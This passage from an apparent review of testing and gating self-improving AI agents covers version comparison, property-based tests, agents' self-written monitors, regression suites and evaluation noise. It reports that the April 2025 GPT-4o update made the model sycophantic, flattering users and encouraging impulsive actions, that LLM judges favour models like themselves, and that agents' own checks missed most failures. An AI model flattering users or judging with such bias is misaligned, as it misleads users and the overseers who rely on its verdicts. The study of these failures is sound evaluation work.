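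The tester can also let both versions continue to a result that anyone can observe. For the van planner, that result is the total number of kilometers. For a game, the tester can copy the state in which the two policies first choose different moves and play on from each choice. Letting each policy finish its own game compares the policies. If the same policy finishes both games, the result is better evidence about the disputed move, although that policy may fail to exploit a good move chosen by the other.

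Mazouni and colleagues describe work by Steinmetz and others that uses outcomes in this way, defining a policy as faulty if another policy does better. The method so far applies only to planning problems with known rules and no chance events. Where chance plays a role, each disagreement may take many runs to settle. The tester also needs a simulator or another safe place to try both choices, and an outcome that can be measured before deciding whether to accept the new version.

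The easiest option is to run a third system and take the majority answer. In the experiment by Ron and colleagues, majority voting among three programs lowered the average number of failures from 387 to 131 per million cases. Much of that gain came from outvoting one program that failed 10,469 times. The other programs averaged 173 failures without any voting. Voting could not remove the mistakes that many programs shared, and the worst groups of three still failed 419 times.

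A majority vote of language models can be less accurate than one good model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the models that were wrong on a question chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. Gorbett and colleagues cite a similar finding that nine leading models acting as judges provided only about as much independent information as two.

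A third system may also favor whichever version resembles it. Goel and colleagues had a large Qwen model grade other models' answers without an answer key. It marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the test. The preference extended to models from other companies. Across nine judges, models that made mistakes similar to the judge's received higher scores, even after the researchers accounted for accuracy.

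This bias can reverse a gate's decision. Return to the two equally accurate versions with 100 disagreements, and suppose that the third system is closely related to the incumbent. On the 50 inputs where only the incumbent is wrong, it repeats the incumbent's mistake 20 times. On the 50 where only the candidate is wrong, it repeats the candidate's mistake 5 times. It otherwise chooses correctly:

| | Votes for the incumbent | Votes for the candidate |
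|---|---|---|
| Only the incumbent is wrong | 20 | 30 |
| Only the candidate is wrong | 45 | 5 |
| Total | 65 | 35 |

The third system is right in 75 of 100 cases, but it makes an equally good candidate look much worse. If it were related to the candidate instead, the same bias could hide a real regression.

Kim and colleagues recommend using known answers to measure a judge's errors separately for each model it grades. For a gate, this means keeping a set of disagreements that people or observed outcomes have already settled. The tester can then check how often the third system recognizes an improvement and how often it recognizes a regression. In the example, it would score 60% on improvements and 90% on regressions, a difference that can't be seen from its overall accuracy of 75%.

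## What can stated properties catch, and does it matter who writes them?

Comparing two versions of a program shows where they differ, but not which one is right. Sometimes a tester can instead state a property, which is a condition that every correct answer must meet, and check each version against it. For example, the planned van round must visit every address once.

Claessen and Hughes (2000) introduced *QuickCheck*, a tool that tests properties of Haskell programs. The tester writes the property and, if the built-in generators of random inputs don't suit, writes a new one. The tool runs the program on 100 inputs by default and reports any counterexample, meaning an input that violates the property.

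Claessen and Hughes tested a program that reverses lists. Reversing two joined lists should give the same result as reversing each one and joining them in the opposite order. When they wrote this property incorrectly, leaving the two lists in their original order, their tool found a counterexample on its first test, the lists [2] and [−2, 1]. The program correctly reversed the joined list to [1, −2, 2], but the incorrect property required [2, 1, −2]. They found that errors were divided about evenly among the program, the property and the generator of test data.

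In general, a property-based test of a program f checks whether

for every input x: pre(x) ⇒ P(x, f(x)).

Here pre(x) means x is a valid input, and P is the property the output must satisfy for any valid input. The test only samples inputs, so it can miss a rare fault. If the property fails on 0.1% of the generated inputs, a test of 100 inputs will miss the fault about 90% of the time.

The condition pre(x) can also make a test much weaker than it looks. Claessen and Hughes tested a program that inserts a number into an ordered list, and had the tool discard any random list that was not in order. Long random lists are rarely in order, so in one run the program passed 100 tests, but 81 of them used a list with at most one element. Claessen and Hughes solved this by writing a generator that produces only ordered lists.

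Randomly generated counterexamples can be large and hard to understand. Andy Gill, an early user of QuickCheck, extended it to look for a smaller input that still fails. This step, called shrinking, is now automatic in tools such as Hypothesis, a property-testing library for Python.

### A tool that splits a list

Suppose an agent writes itself a tool that splits a list of messages into batches of n. The tool makes as many full batches as it can and forgets any messages left over. The tester states that joining the batches must give back the original list. A test might then run as follows:

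1. The generator produces 20 messages and a batch size of 5. The tool returns four full batches, and the test passes.
2. The generator produces 37 messages and a batch size of 5. The tool returns seven batches containing 35 messages, and the test fails.
3. The testing library removes messages and lowers the batch size for as long as the test keeps failing.
4. It stops at one message and a batch size of 2, for which the tool returns nothing.

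The smallest failing case makes the cause much easier to see than 37 messages would.

This property alone would accept a tool that returns the whole list as one batch. The tester can add that every batch except the last must contain exactly n messages, and the last between 1 and n. Only one answer then satisfies the properties for any given list, so they are as good as a complete set of expected answers, though few tasks allow this.

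### A budget across a sequence of actions

Some faults appear only after several actions. Suppose an agent writes a purchasing tool with a $100 budget. The tool approves a purchase if it would keep recorded spending at or below $100. When the agent cancels an order, the tool subtracts the price from recorded spending without checking whether the agent has already canceled that order.

The property is that actual spending never exceeds $100. The generator now produces sequences of purchases and cancellations, and the tester checks the property after every action. A failing sequence of 40 actions might shrink to these four:

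| Action | Spending recorded by the tool | Actual spending |
|---|---|---|
| Buy A for $1 | $1 | $1 |
| Cancel A | $0 | $0 |
| Cancel A again | −$1 | $0 |
| Buy B for $101 | $100 | $101 |

The test must calculate spending separately, by adding up the prices of all orders that are still active. The tool's own record never exceeds $100, so a property that relied on it would always pass. The generator also matters, because one that picked order numbers at random from a million possibilities would almost never cancel the same order twice.

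### What properties express well and badly

The budget property is a prohibition. The batch property is a conservation rule, because no message may be lost or added. Properties can also require actions in a certain order, such as an agent running its tests before it publishes code. Anyone can recognize a violation of these rules in a record of what happened, and the rules stay valid when the agent finds a better strategy.

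Stated properties are a weak test of whether a strategy is good. An agent that buys nothing never exceeds its budget, so a prohibition needs to be paired with a property that requires progress. In Breakout, for example, a tester could require the policy to break at least one brick every few thousand steps while any remain. This would have exposed the repeating path that held Weng's agent at 387 points, without prescribing any moves. But a policy that broke bricks at only that minimum rate would also pass. A tester can't write a property that identifies the better of two strategies without knowing what makes a strategy good, and often nobody knows that yet when a strategy is novel.

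Some faults are also hard to test in this way even when the rule is clear. According to *PBT-Bench* (Jing, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a fault is testable only if it violates a stated rule, a generator can produce inputs that trigger it, and those inputs trigger it every time. Faults in screen layout or network timing often don't meet these conditions. The test must also be able to observe the behavior in question. *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests* (Naziri, Qin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of cronie, a program that runs scheduled jobs. A test must exceed one of cronie's limits to reveal how cronie has interpreted a line of the schedule.

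### When language models write the properties

Finding good properties takes time and knowledge of the program, which has kept property-based testing less common than testing with fixed examples. In *Agentic Property-Based Testing*, Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues (2025) gave this work to an agent based on Claude Opus 4.1. The agent read a Python module and its documentation, used them to propose properties that the code was meant to have, then wrote and ran tests. When a test failed, the agent judged whether the program or the test was at fault. It rewrote faulty tests and reported the remaining failures as bugs.

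The agent examined 933 modules from 100 popular packages and wrote 984 bug reports. Two of the researchers reviewed 50 of the reports. They judged 56% to be valid bugs (95% confidence interval 42% to 70%) and would have reported only 32% to the developers. The 50 reports came from the 80% that a language model had scored highest, so the valid share of all 984 may be lower. The reviewers also often disagreed before they settled on a joint verdict. With a stricter scoring system, 18 of the 21 top-scoring reports were valid.

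One bug resembled the batch example. A function in a cloud-computing package was supposed to split a dictionary into parts, but it returned the first part repeatedly. The agent exposed the bug by checking whether the parts added up to the original. It also found that NumPy, a widely used numerical library, sometimes produced negative samples from a distribution that allows only positive ones. The developers of both packages accepted corrections.

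Other reports show that a reasonable property can be wrong. In one, the agent tested whether a function that calculates the date of Easter always returns a Sunday, and found that one setting returned a Friday for the year 2480. The maintainers replied that this was intended, because the function supports different calendars. Maaz and colleagues acknowledge that their agent cannot tell a deliberate design choice from a bug.

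Nobody knows how many bugs real packages contain, so a study of them cannot count misses. Jing and colleagues therefore planted 365 bugs in 40 Python libraries. When told to write property-based tests, nine models each found between 42% and 83% of the bugs. These bugs were harder than average because the researchers had removed or redesigned problems that two models solved completely. Different models missed different bugs, and eight of the models, each tried with two prompts, together reliably found all but two.

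The prompt could matter as much as the model. One prompt asked for property-based tests of everything the documentation promised, and the other asked only for a test that exposes a bug. Depending on the model, the share of bugs found with the first prompt ranged from 8 percentage points lower to 42 points higher than with the second. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote strong property tests when asked for them, but with the second prompt it stopped after exposing one bug.

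Naziri and colleagues ran the agent designed by Maaz and colleagues, with newer models, on ten larger programs, including databases and compilers. They filed 180 bug reports, 44 of which duplicated other people's independent reports. Of the remaining 136, maintainers confirmed 65, rejected 3 and had not yet answered 68. The share of valid reports looks much higher than in the earlier study, but maintainers may answer the clearest reports first. On the compilers, a specialized tool called MetaMut found 23 crashes and the agent only 4, with none in common. However, most of the bugs the agent found across the ten programs were wrong results, which a search for crashes cannot detect.

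In that study, 78% of the tests checked a property that came from the program's documentation, where the agent could read what the program should do. An agent that writes its own policy by trial and error usually has no such text, apart from notes it wrote itself.

### Agents checking their own programs

Cao and colleagues studied agents in this position. The agents wrote programs for five tasks: playing the arcade games Seaquest and Kangaroo, playing the survival game Craftax, adding and removing servers (autoscaling), and compiling a daily report from several applications (AppWorld). Most of the results are for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The researchers repeated parts of the study with Claude Code and five open models.

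The agents also had to write runtime checks, or assertions. In *A Literature Survey of Assertions in Software Testing*, Taromirad and Runeson (2023) describe an assertion as a condition placed in a program to test its behavior as it runs. Each rule in a program came with the assumptions it relied on, and each assumption had a check that ran at every step. The check could confirm the assumption, contradict it or give no verdict. In most tasks, a check raised an alarm once it had produced at least three contradictions and more contradictions than confirmations, but in AppWorld one contradiction was enough.

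After the programs reached high scores, the researchers froze them and changed the environment. For example, they made new servers take fifteen minutes to start instead of three. Isolated AI sessions wrote most of the changes without access to the programs. A program failed if it kept less than half of its original performance, and a check missed the failure if it raised an alarm in fewer than five of ten episodes.

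The researchers compared these checks with two detectors that they added from outside. The outcome rule watched for a program's successes to fall by more than half. The general monitor learned the normal range of many statistics from 20 ordinary runs, such as how often each kind of object moved or vanished, and raised an alarm when a run left those ranges. The table shows the share of failures that each one missed for the Codex programs:

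| Task | Failures | Program's own checks | Outcome rule | General monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seaquest | 168 | 52% | 7% | 5% |
| Kangaroo | 22 | 55% | 9% | 18% |
| Autoscaling | 25 | 64% | 8% | 0% |
| AppWorld | 28 | 89% | not available | 61% |
| Craftax | 8 | 0% | 25% | 0% |

Outside Seaquest, the study had few independent programs with checks. The 95% interval for the share of failures missed in Kangaroo runs from 13% to 91%, and the Craftax result is based on three programs. The Seaquest failures were also concentrated in a few changes. The AppWorld result is the firmest. The researchers had to redefine failure after two earlier definitions produced too few cases, but they committed to the new definition before repeating the test with 16 new programs. The checks in those programs missed 95% of the failures.

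The next table shows how often each detector raised an alarm when nothing had changed, and how often it raised one when the environment had changed but the program still worked:

| Task | Own checks: no change | Own checks: still works | Outcome rule: no change | Outcome rule: still works | General monitor: no change | General monitor: still works |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seaquest | 21% | 23% | 5% | 11% | 3% | 69% |
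| Kangaroo | 0% | 8% | 3% | 0% | 2% | 58% |
| Autoscaling | 0% | 13% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 52% |
| AppWorld | 0% | 0% | not available | not available | 14% | 40% |
| Craftax | 10% | 32% | 0% | 7% | 68% | 100% |

In Seaquest, the programs' own checks missed half of the failures and raised alarms in a fifth of ordinary episodes. A more sensitive rule, which raised an alarm at the first contradiction, would have missed only 11% of the failures but raised alarms in 79% of ordinary episodes.

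The general monitor caught most failures in three of the tasks, but it reacted to nearly any change, harmful or not. It was useless in Craftax. It also had two advantages over the programs' own checks, since it had 20 normal runs for comparison and the researchers had developed it on Seaquest. As a gate, it would probably reject many good candidates, because a better policy also produces unusual statistics. The outcome rule was the best of the three wherever the program could observe its own success.

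When the researchers called Codex back without telling it what had changed, it repaired 69 of the 77 missed failures in Seaquest and all of those in autoscaling and AppWorld. They then replayed recorded runs as ten-day deployments in which the environment changed before day 4. On a scale where an undisturbed Seaquest program scores 1, a failing program scored 0.35 when no call was made to the agent, 0.46 when the program's own checks triggered the call and 0.81 when the general monitor did. A perfect repairer would have raised the 0.46 by only 0.01. The replay allowed one call per deployment, so an early false alarm used it up. If false alarms had not used up the call, the programs' own checks would have reached 0.60.

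### The divers that swam away

In Seaquest, the player steers a submarine, picks up divers and brings them to the surface. One Codex program had a rule for pursuing divers and checked that touching a diver added one to the number on board. The researchers then made divers swim away whenever the submarine came near. The submarine never touched a diver again, so the check never passed or failed. Rescues fell from 3.6 per episode to zero, and the program raised no alarm in any of the ten episodes.

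The check was correct, but its condition was never met. The same thing happens in property-based testing when the precondition pre(x) is false for almost every input. QuickCheck reports how many tests met the condition, so the tester can notice the problem, but the Seaquest program did not track how often its check applied.

Such a count would have revealed most of the missed failures. Cao and colleagues used ordinary runs to learn how often each check normally contradicted its assumption, and raised an alarm when the number was unusual. This method missed 61% of the Seaquest failures. When they also tracked how often each check confirmed its assumption, the method missed 15% and raised false alarms in 4% of ordinary episodes. They had chosen the settings using the same data, which makes the result look better than it should. With the same settings, the method missed 11% to 20% of failures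 for other groups of Codex programs and 48% for programs by the six other models.

The researchers also tested whether the checks simply covered too little. They left the programs alone and added relations, each of which tracked one statistic of one recorded variable. When they chose relations that they knew would react to the change, the misses in Seaquest fell from 52% to 4%. The same number of unrelated ones left them at 50%. They then drew relations at random, which required no knowledge of the change:

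| Random relations added | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seaquest failures missed | 51% | 47% | 40% | 25% | 14% | 4% |

Each added relation removed roughly 8% of the remaining misses. With 32 random relations, the misses also fell to 4% in autoscaling and 15% in Kangaroo. A failure usually disturbs many statistics at once, so even a random selection is likely to include an affected one.

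These relations came from the general monitor's list, so they probably also tend to react to harmless changes. The experiment shows that the records contained signs of the failures, but not that an agent would know where to look for them.

### Telling the agent what the checks are for

The standard Seaquest instructions told the agent to check what its rules relied on, but didn't mention that the program would later run alone. For 16 new Codex sessions, the researchers added a paragraph explaining that the game might change, that nobody would be watching, and that only a failed check could call the agent back for repairs. The paragraph also asked for checks that would fail whenever the program could no longer do its job, but not during normal play.

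They repeated the experiment in AppWorld with Codex and three open models. False alarms here are alarms when nothing had changed:

| Model and task | Misses: standard | Misses: purpose stated | False alarms: standard | False alarms: purpose stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, Seaquest | 69% | 6% | 6% | 10% |
| Codex, AppWorld | 95% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, AppWorld | 94% | 84% | 0% | 0% |
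| Mistral-Medium-3.5, AppWorld | 51% | 87% | 50% | 13% |
| gemma-4-31B, AppWorld | 86% | 100% | 14% | 0% |

The researchers had predicted in writing that Codex would still miss at least 30% of the failures in Seaquest and at least half of those in AppWorld, but it missed fewer than predicted in both. The open models gained little or nothing. Mistral's low miss rate under the standard instructions is misleading, because half of its programs raised an alarm every day, whatever happened.

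In Seaquest, all 16 of the new Codex programs included a check on progress, such as requiring the submarine to deliver six divers within a certain time. None of the 16 programs written under the standard instructions had one. Without these progress checks, the new programs would have missed 70% of their failures, about the same share as the old programs. The improvement therefore came from adding a property that tied the checks to the goal, not from the agent getting better at checking its assumptions about the game.

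Since an AppWorld program cannot check whether its report is correct, Codex compared different ways of obtaining the same information. For instance, a filtered search should return the same entries as filtering the full list afterwards. Codex chose these properties, known as metamorphic relations, without help from a tester. Checking them lowered the share of ordinary days with correct reports to 96%, compared with 100% for the standard programs.

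The wording of the request matters, because asking for more checks can lead to too many false alarms. In a separate Seaquest experiment, the researchers told Codex to write monitors that recorded every kind of object and the range of every number. These monitors missed no failures, but they raised alarms in 99.8% of normal episodes. The researchers then told Codex to set aside some normal episodes and test each monitor on them. Every monitor passed its final test, which typically covered six episodes, but the false-alarm rate in the full evaluation was still 99.6%.

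Simply asking for a separate monitor worked better than relying on the checks written alongside the programs, which missed 52% of the 168 Seaquest failures. Monitors written by the session that had written the program missed 27%, and monitors from a fresh session of the same model missed 33%, so a fresh author brought no advantage in this case. The choice of model made a larger difference. In autoscaling, the monitors that Codex wrote on request missed none of its programs' failures, while the weakest open model's monitors missed 62%.

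The improvement loop evaluated versions only by their task score, so a rewrite could weaken the checks without penalty. Cao and colleagues did not test a loop that also rewards versions for detecting failures. A tester could score detection by running each candidate in a few deliberately altered environments.

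## Can a record of past behavior decide which rewrites to keep?

A tester who can't state what a program should do can still record what it does. The tester runs the accepted version on a set of inputs, saves the results, and requires every later version to reproduce them. Engineers call the saved inputs and results a regression suite. Unlike a side-by-side comparison of two versions, it still works after the old version is gone.

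*Characterization Testing* shows how to write such a test without knowing the right answer. In its example, a function seems to remove formatting tags from text, but its code is too tangled to follow. The programmer passes it "plain text" and deliberately states a wrong expected result, "null". The test fails, and the error message shows that the function returned "plain text". The programmer copies this into the test, which now passes. The same procedure shows that the function turns "<>" into an empty text, and nobody can tell from the code alone whether that is a bug. Feathers argues that once people use a system, it in a way "becomes its own specification". Feathers once fixed a bug and received complaints from users who had relied on it.

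### How a suite preserves mistakes

Suppose the current van planner wrongly treats a bridge as closed. If a candidate rewrite uses the bridge to shorten the trip, a test that requires the current planner's recorded route will reject it, while a test that compares only route lengths will accept it.

Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, measured how often recorded tests preserve mistakes when a language model writes them. They took 145 past changes to three Python projects and planted small faults that the projects' own tests did not catch. For each fault, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote a test of the changed code without seeing the correct version. The researchers then ran the test on both versions:

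| Result of the generated test | SciPy | Qiskit | pandas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes only on the faulty code | 16.9% | 8.4% | 16.9% |
| Passes only on the correct code | 2.6% | 2.4% | 4.8% |
| Passes on both | 64.6% | 69.5% | 41.4% |
| Fails on both | 15.9% | 19.7% | 37.0% |

A test that passes only on the faulty code will fail once someone fixes the fault. In SciPy, for example, one planted fault made an ordinary function call raise an error, and the generated test required that error. A test that passes only on the correct code exposes the fault, but a standard test generator would discard it because it keeps only tests that pass on the current code. The researchers kept these tests to count them.

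They also followed the tests that enforced faults through the projects' later changes. Between 83% and 91% still enforced their fault at the end, and nearly all the rest no longer did because someone had rewritten the faulty code. The projects' own tests eventually exposed 36% of these faults in SciPy, but less than 8% in Qiskit and pandas. Real faults may behave differently from small planted ones. Still, an agent that builds its test suite this way from a faulty current version risks rejecting the rewrite that corrects the fault.

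### Measuring how much a suite notices

A suite can also miss regressions because its tests are too weak. Engineers estimate this weakness with mutation testing. They make many copies of a program, each with a small change, and count how many of these mutants the tests detect.

The purchasing tool approves a purchase if spending stays at or below $100. A mutant might approve it only if spending stays below $100. A test that spends $50 passes on both versions, but a test that spends exactly $100 fails on the mutant and so "kills" it. The mutation score is the share of mutants that the test suite kills.

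Some mutants behave exactly like the original, so no test can kill them. For example, if all prices are whole dollars, "below $101" means the same as "at or below $100". No general procedure can identify every such mutant, as *Learning from Mutants* (2026) notes. A high score also doesn't guarantee that a suite will catch real faults. *Four Ways to Forge a Bundle My Own Verifier Calls Clean* (2026) cites research on 357 real faults in five applications, which found that common mutants were good stand-ins for 73% of the faults, but 17% corresponded to no mutant.

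### Detecting changes to an agent's own code

In *Small but Mighty*, Cheng, Cheng and colleagues (2026) used mutation testing to build test suites for agents that rewrite their own harness, the code that prompts the language model, carries out its commands and records the results. Their tool, TeSearch, prompts a language model up to 50 times to write a suite for one module (a file of code). Each prompt includes earlier suites, the lines of code that the better of these never ran, and the mutants it failed to kill. A suite's score is the share of lines it runs multiplied by its mutation score. TeSearch returns the smallest suite among those tied for the highest score.

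The researchers tried this on eight modules of mini-swe-agent, a small open-source coding agent. GPT-5.4 rewrote each module 64 times, following paired instructions. One instruction in each pair was for an edit that preserves behavior, such as storing the result of a function for reuse when it depends only on the function's inputs. The other was for a similar edit containing a typical mistake, such as storing the result of a function that reads the clock. One rewrite of the second kind put the same outdated timestamp on everything the agent observed.

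Two people checked whether each rewrite did what its instruction asked, which left 470 rewrites. The gate rejected a rewrite if it failed a test that the original module had passed:

| | Repository's own tests | TeSearch |
|---|---|---|
| Behavior-changing rewrites rejected | 55 of 217 (25.3%) | 130 of 217 (59.9%) |
| Equivalent rewrites rejected | 0 of 253 | 10 of 253 (4.0%) |
| Average time per decision | 5.9 seconds | 3.5 seconds |

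The repository's tests mostly checked that each module did its job. The TeSearch suites also checked details, such as default values and the separators between pieces of text. In the module that turns messages into text for display, the repository's tests caught 2 of 35 behavior changes and the TeSearch suite caught 21. Across all eight modules, the sum of the two error rates fell from 75% to 44%, but TeSearch still missed 87 changes.

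These figures measure how well the suites detect changes in behavior, whether or not those changes are harmful. The people who checked the rewrites labeled them by whether behavior changed, and every instruction for changing behavior described a mistake. The experiment therefore included no rewrites meant to improve behavior, and the 4.0% does not measure how often the gate would reject one. The gate would reject any improvement that a test detected as a change, so it suits rewrites meant only to make the code faster, cheaper or tidier, not those meant to improve a policy.

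### Tests drawn from a skill's history

Agents also improve by editing their skills, or packaged instructions and scripts. The usual gate keeps any edit that raises an average score, according to Wang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, but an average can rise while an old ability disappears. Yi, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Regression-Test*, instead give each skill its own regression suite, which works as follows:

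1. The system stores up to 64 past runs in which the agent used the skill. Each record contains the task, the tool calls, the answer and a verdict on whether the answer was right.
2. A language model turns these runs into eight tests and marks each one as critical or as a warning. An outcome test requires an answer equivalent to one that was right before. A trace test requires a step in the process, such as converting units before calling a tool. A negative test forbids something that went wrong in a failed run.
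3. When the agent proposes an edit, the system runs the edited skill on all eight tests. If it passes them all, the system commits the edit.
4. If more than half of the eight tests are critical ones that the edit fails, the system rejects it at once and keeps the old version (a rollback).
5. In all other cases, the agent sees the failures and gets up to three attempts at a repair. Every attempt faces the same eight tests. If any test still fails after the third, the old version stays.

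Yi and colleagues illustrate this with an invented example. A skill searches for passages of text, removes duplicates and ranks the rest by relevance. The agent replaces the ranking program with a better one but accidentally drops the step that removes duplicates. On searches that return no duplicates, the answers stay the same, so the outcome tests pass. A trace test, which requires the skill to remove duplicates before ranking, fails on a search that returns many duplicates. The system tells the agent which input failed, what the test required and what happened instead. The agent restores the missing step and keeps the better ranking program. The revised skill passes the unchanged tests, and the system accepts the edit.

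A trace test can also be too strict. If the new ranking program removed duplicates itself, the separate step would be unnecessary, but a rewrite that skipped it would still fail the trace test.

Yi and colleagues tested the method on three sets of tasks with four systems that propose edits. After 600 or 1,000 rounds of editing, accuracy on old tasks was 8.3 to 11.4 percentage points higher than without the suites, and accuracy on new tasks was 0.8 to 1.5 points lower. In the combination of task set and system with the largest gain on old tasks, accuracy on those tasks rose from 47.6% to 59.0% with the suites, while accuracy on new tasks fell from 62.4% to 60.9%. Most of their other detailed experiments use this combination.

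The outcome tests only slightly reduced accuracy on new tasks, partly because they accepted any equivalent answer. When the researchers required exact matches, the system rejected 33% of proposed edits, up from 14%. Accuracy on old tasks fell by 0.4 points less, but accuracy on new tasks dropped to 54.1%. Without the repair step, the original tests protected old tasks almost as well, but accuracy on new tasks was 3.2 points lower.

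Freezing the tests during repair also made a difference. The researchers counted how many repaired and accepted versions did worse on held-out old tasks:

| Tests used during repair | Repaired versions that regressed | All accepted versions that regressed |
|---|---|---|
| The same tests throughout | 9% | 6.0% |
| New tests from the skill's history at each attempt | 13% | 6.8% |
| New tests written with the candidate in view | 24% | 8.9% |

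If the tests change between attempts, a bad edit may pass only because the new tests are easier. If the test writer sees the candidate, the tests can also repeat its mistakes. The differences are smaller across all accepted versions because most edits pass without repair. Outside the repair step, keeping old tests mainly saved time. Writing eight new tests for every update protected old tasks equally well, but checking then added 23% to the running time instead of 14%.

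The researchers prepared 300 harmful and 300 harmless edits. The system missed 11% of the harmful ones and rejected 8% of the harmless ones. The harmless edits included 92 bug fixes, and the system rejected only 5% of these, so it was not simply rejecting every edit that changed behavior. It did somewhat worse on 150 edits that agents had proposed.

Another test replayed 204 past changes to a public collection of skills. Developers had to repair an old behavior after 23 of these changes. The system would have rejected 7 of the 23, accepted 4 after a repair and accepted 12 outright. It would also have rejected 9 changes that needed no later repair, although some of those may have caused harm that nobody fixed.

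### What coverage guarantees

A suite can protect only the behavior it tests. Yi and colleagues express this as a limit on how much an accepted edit can damage old tasks. Suppose each task earns a reward between 0 and 1, and call a task covered if passing the suite guarantees that its reward does not fall. Covered tasks then lose nothing, and each uncovered task loses at most 1. If Cov is the share of old tasks that are covered, then

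average loss ≤ 1 − Cov.

With coverage of 0.71, one edit can lower average accuracy by at most 29 percentage points. With coverage of 0.89, the limit is 11 points. The researchers measured these two levels of coverage, and one in between, for suites that they updated at different rates:

| Suite | Coverage | Limit for one edit | Loss measured over the whole run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never updated | 0.71 | 29 points | 10.6 points |
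| Updated every 50 rounds | 0.86 | 14 points | 7.3 points |
| Updated after every edit | 0.89 | 11 points | 6.9 points |

The two columns are not directly comparable because the limit applies to a single edit to one skill, while the measured loss built up over 1,000 rounds. In principle, several edits could each cause a loss close to the limit.

The guarantee is also weaker than it looks because nobody can observe coverage in the sense the proof requires. The researchers instead counted a task as covered if it resembled one of the suite's test inputs, which doesn't guarantee that its reward is safe. By that count, 86% of old tasks were covered. Covered tasks lost reward after 4% of accepted edits, compared with 18% for uncovered tasks, so the tests did help. But covered tasks still accounted for 58% of the total loss because there were so many more of them.

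A second version of the limit allows for this. If passing the suite fails to protect a covered task with probability at most ε, then

expected loss ≤ 1 − Cov + ε × Cov.

The researchers measured ε at 2.5% for tests that a program could check and 7% for tests that needed language models as judges. With ε at 7%, the limit rises from 29 to 34 points at coverage 0.71, and from 11 to 17 points at coverage 0.89.

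A suite of eight tests can easily miss something important. In one case, an edit narrowed a skill so that it applied to only one customer. The skill's answers to the recorded inputs stayed the same, because none of the eight tests involved any other customer. Expanding the suite to twelve tests exposed the mistake.

### Where trusted answers enter

This method still needs an oracle, because every recorded run comes with a verdict on its answer. The verdict came from a program for one set of tasks, from an exact comparison with the known answer for another, and from a language model for the third. The system writes outcome tests only from runs with a favorable verdict. Without such verdicts, an agent could still record its runs, but it could not separate the ones to preserve from the ones to avoid.

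The system also uses known answers to remove outdated tests. If a candidate's answer contradicts an outcome test but matches the known answer, the system retires the test instead of rejecting the candidate. To check this rule, the researchers recorded wrong outputs of 60 skills as if they had been right, then proposed the correct fixes. The rule reduced the share of fixes that the suites blocked from 31% to 8%, and increased the share of harmful edits they missed from 11% to 12%. It cannot help when the known answer is wrong or missing.

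Trace tests are harder to retire because a known answer can confirm a result but not which steps were necessary. The system rewrites its tests every 50 rounds, but it draws them from the accepted version, which may still use the old method. When two tests contradict each other, the system gives priority to the critical one, then to the one based on the more recent version. If neither rule settles the conflict, it suspends both tests and asks a person to decide.

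The system also discards any new test that the accepted version fails. This stops a faulty test from blocking every edit, but if a regression has already entered the accepted version, the system will also discard any new test that would expose it. Carrying old critical tests forward reduces this risk. By the end of the run, the suites still covered 91% of the kinds of behavior they had protected at the start when critical tests were carried forward, compared with 78% otherwise.

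### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

An organization can have many tests and still lack the one it needs. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, but it also endorsed their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the evidence the company had before the release:

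- Its evaluations on fixed sets of questions, including those about behavior, generally looked good.
- The small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it.
- Some expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off. Some were more concerned about its tone and style, and none of the hands-on testing explicitly flagged sycophancy.
- No evaluation in the release process measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk and researchers were studying related problems.

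OpenAI gave the favorable measurements more weight than the experts' impressions and released the update because users had responded well. It later called this the wrong decision. User approval was especially weak evidence against sycophancy, because people often like a model that agrees with them.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One of them rewarded the model during training for responses that users had marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Testing each change separately can miss this kind of problem in skills as well. Yi and colleagues edited two skills that shared a piece of code and checked each edit only against its own skill's test suite. In 29% of 180 cases, at least one skill ended up broken. Also testing the two edited skills together reduced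 this to 18%.

A record of the earlier GPT-4o's answers could have exposed the change, but only if it had included conversations that invite flattery, such as a user asking for praise of a reckless plan. Someone would also have had to decide that agreeing with users more often was a fault.

The release began on April 24 and finished the next day. By April 27, OpenAI could see from early use that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and started restoring the previous version on April 28, which took about a day. It then began adding sycophancy evaluations to its release process and committed to blocking releases over behavioral problems even when user tests look good.

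## How is a regression told apart from chance?

A gate that compares scores has to allow for chance, because the same version of an agent can score differently each time it runs. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran each of twelve coding-agent configurations ten times on the 500 problems of SWE-bench Verified. The best and worst of the ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the configuration.

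Setting the model's temperature (how randomly it picks its next word) to zero did not remove the variation. Tiny rounding differences in the hardware can still change a word, which may change everything after it. In one pair of runs, the first 93 tokens (words or parts of words) were identical. After that, one run searched a single file and put its change in the wrong place, while the other searched the whole directory and solved the problem.

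A typical configuration's scores had a standard deviation of 1.5 points across runs. With that much variation, one run of an unchanged agent will score at least 2 points below another about 17% of the time, so a single run of each version can't show whether a rewrite lowered the score by 2 points. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that an 80% chance of detecting a 2-point change requires about 9 runs of each version. Detecting a 1-point change takes 36 runs, or 18,000 attempted problems, per version.

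### Giving both versions the same cases

The candidate can look worse than the incumbent just because it happened to get harder address lists. Giving both versions the same cases prevents this. Sengupta (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*, describes a gate that also gives both versions the same random seed for each task. In a simulated game, this keeps the chance events the same until the two versions' moves diverge.

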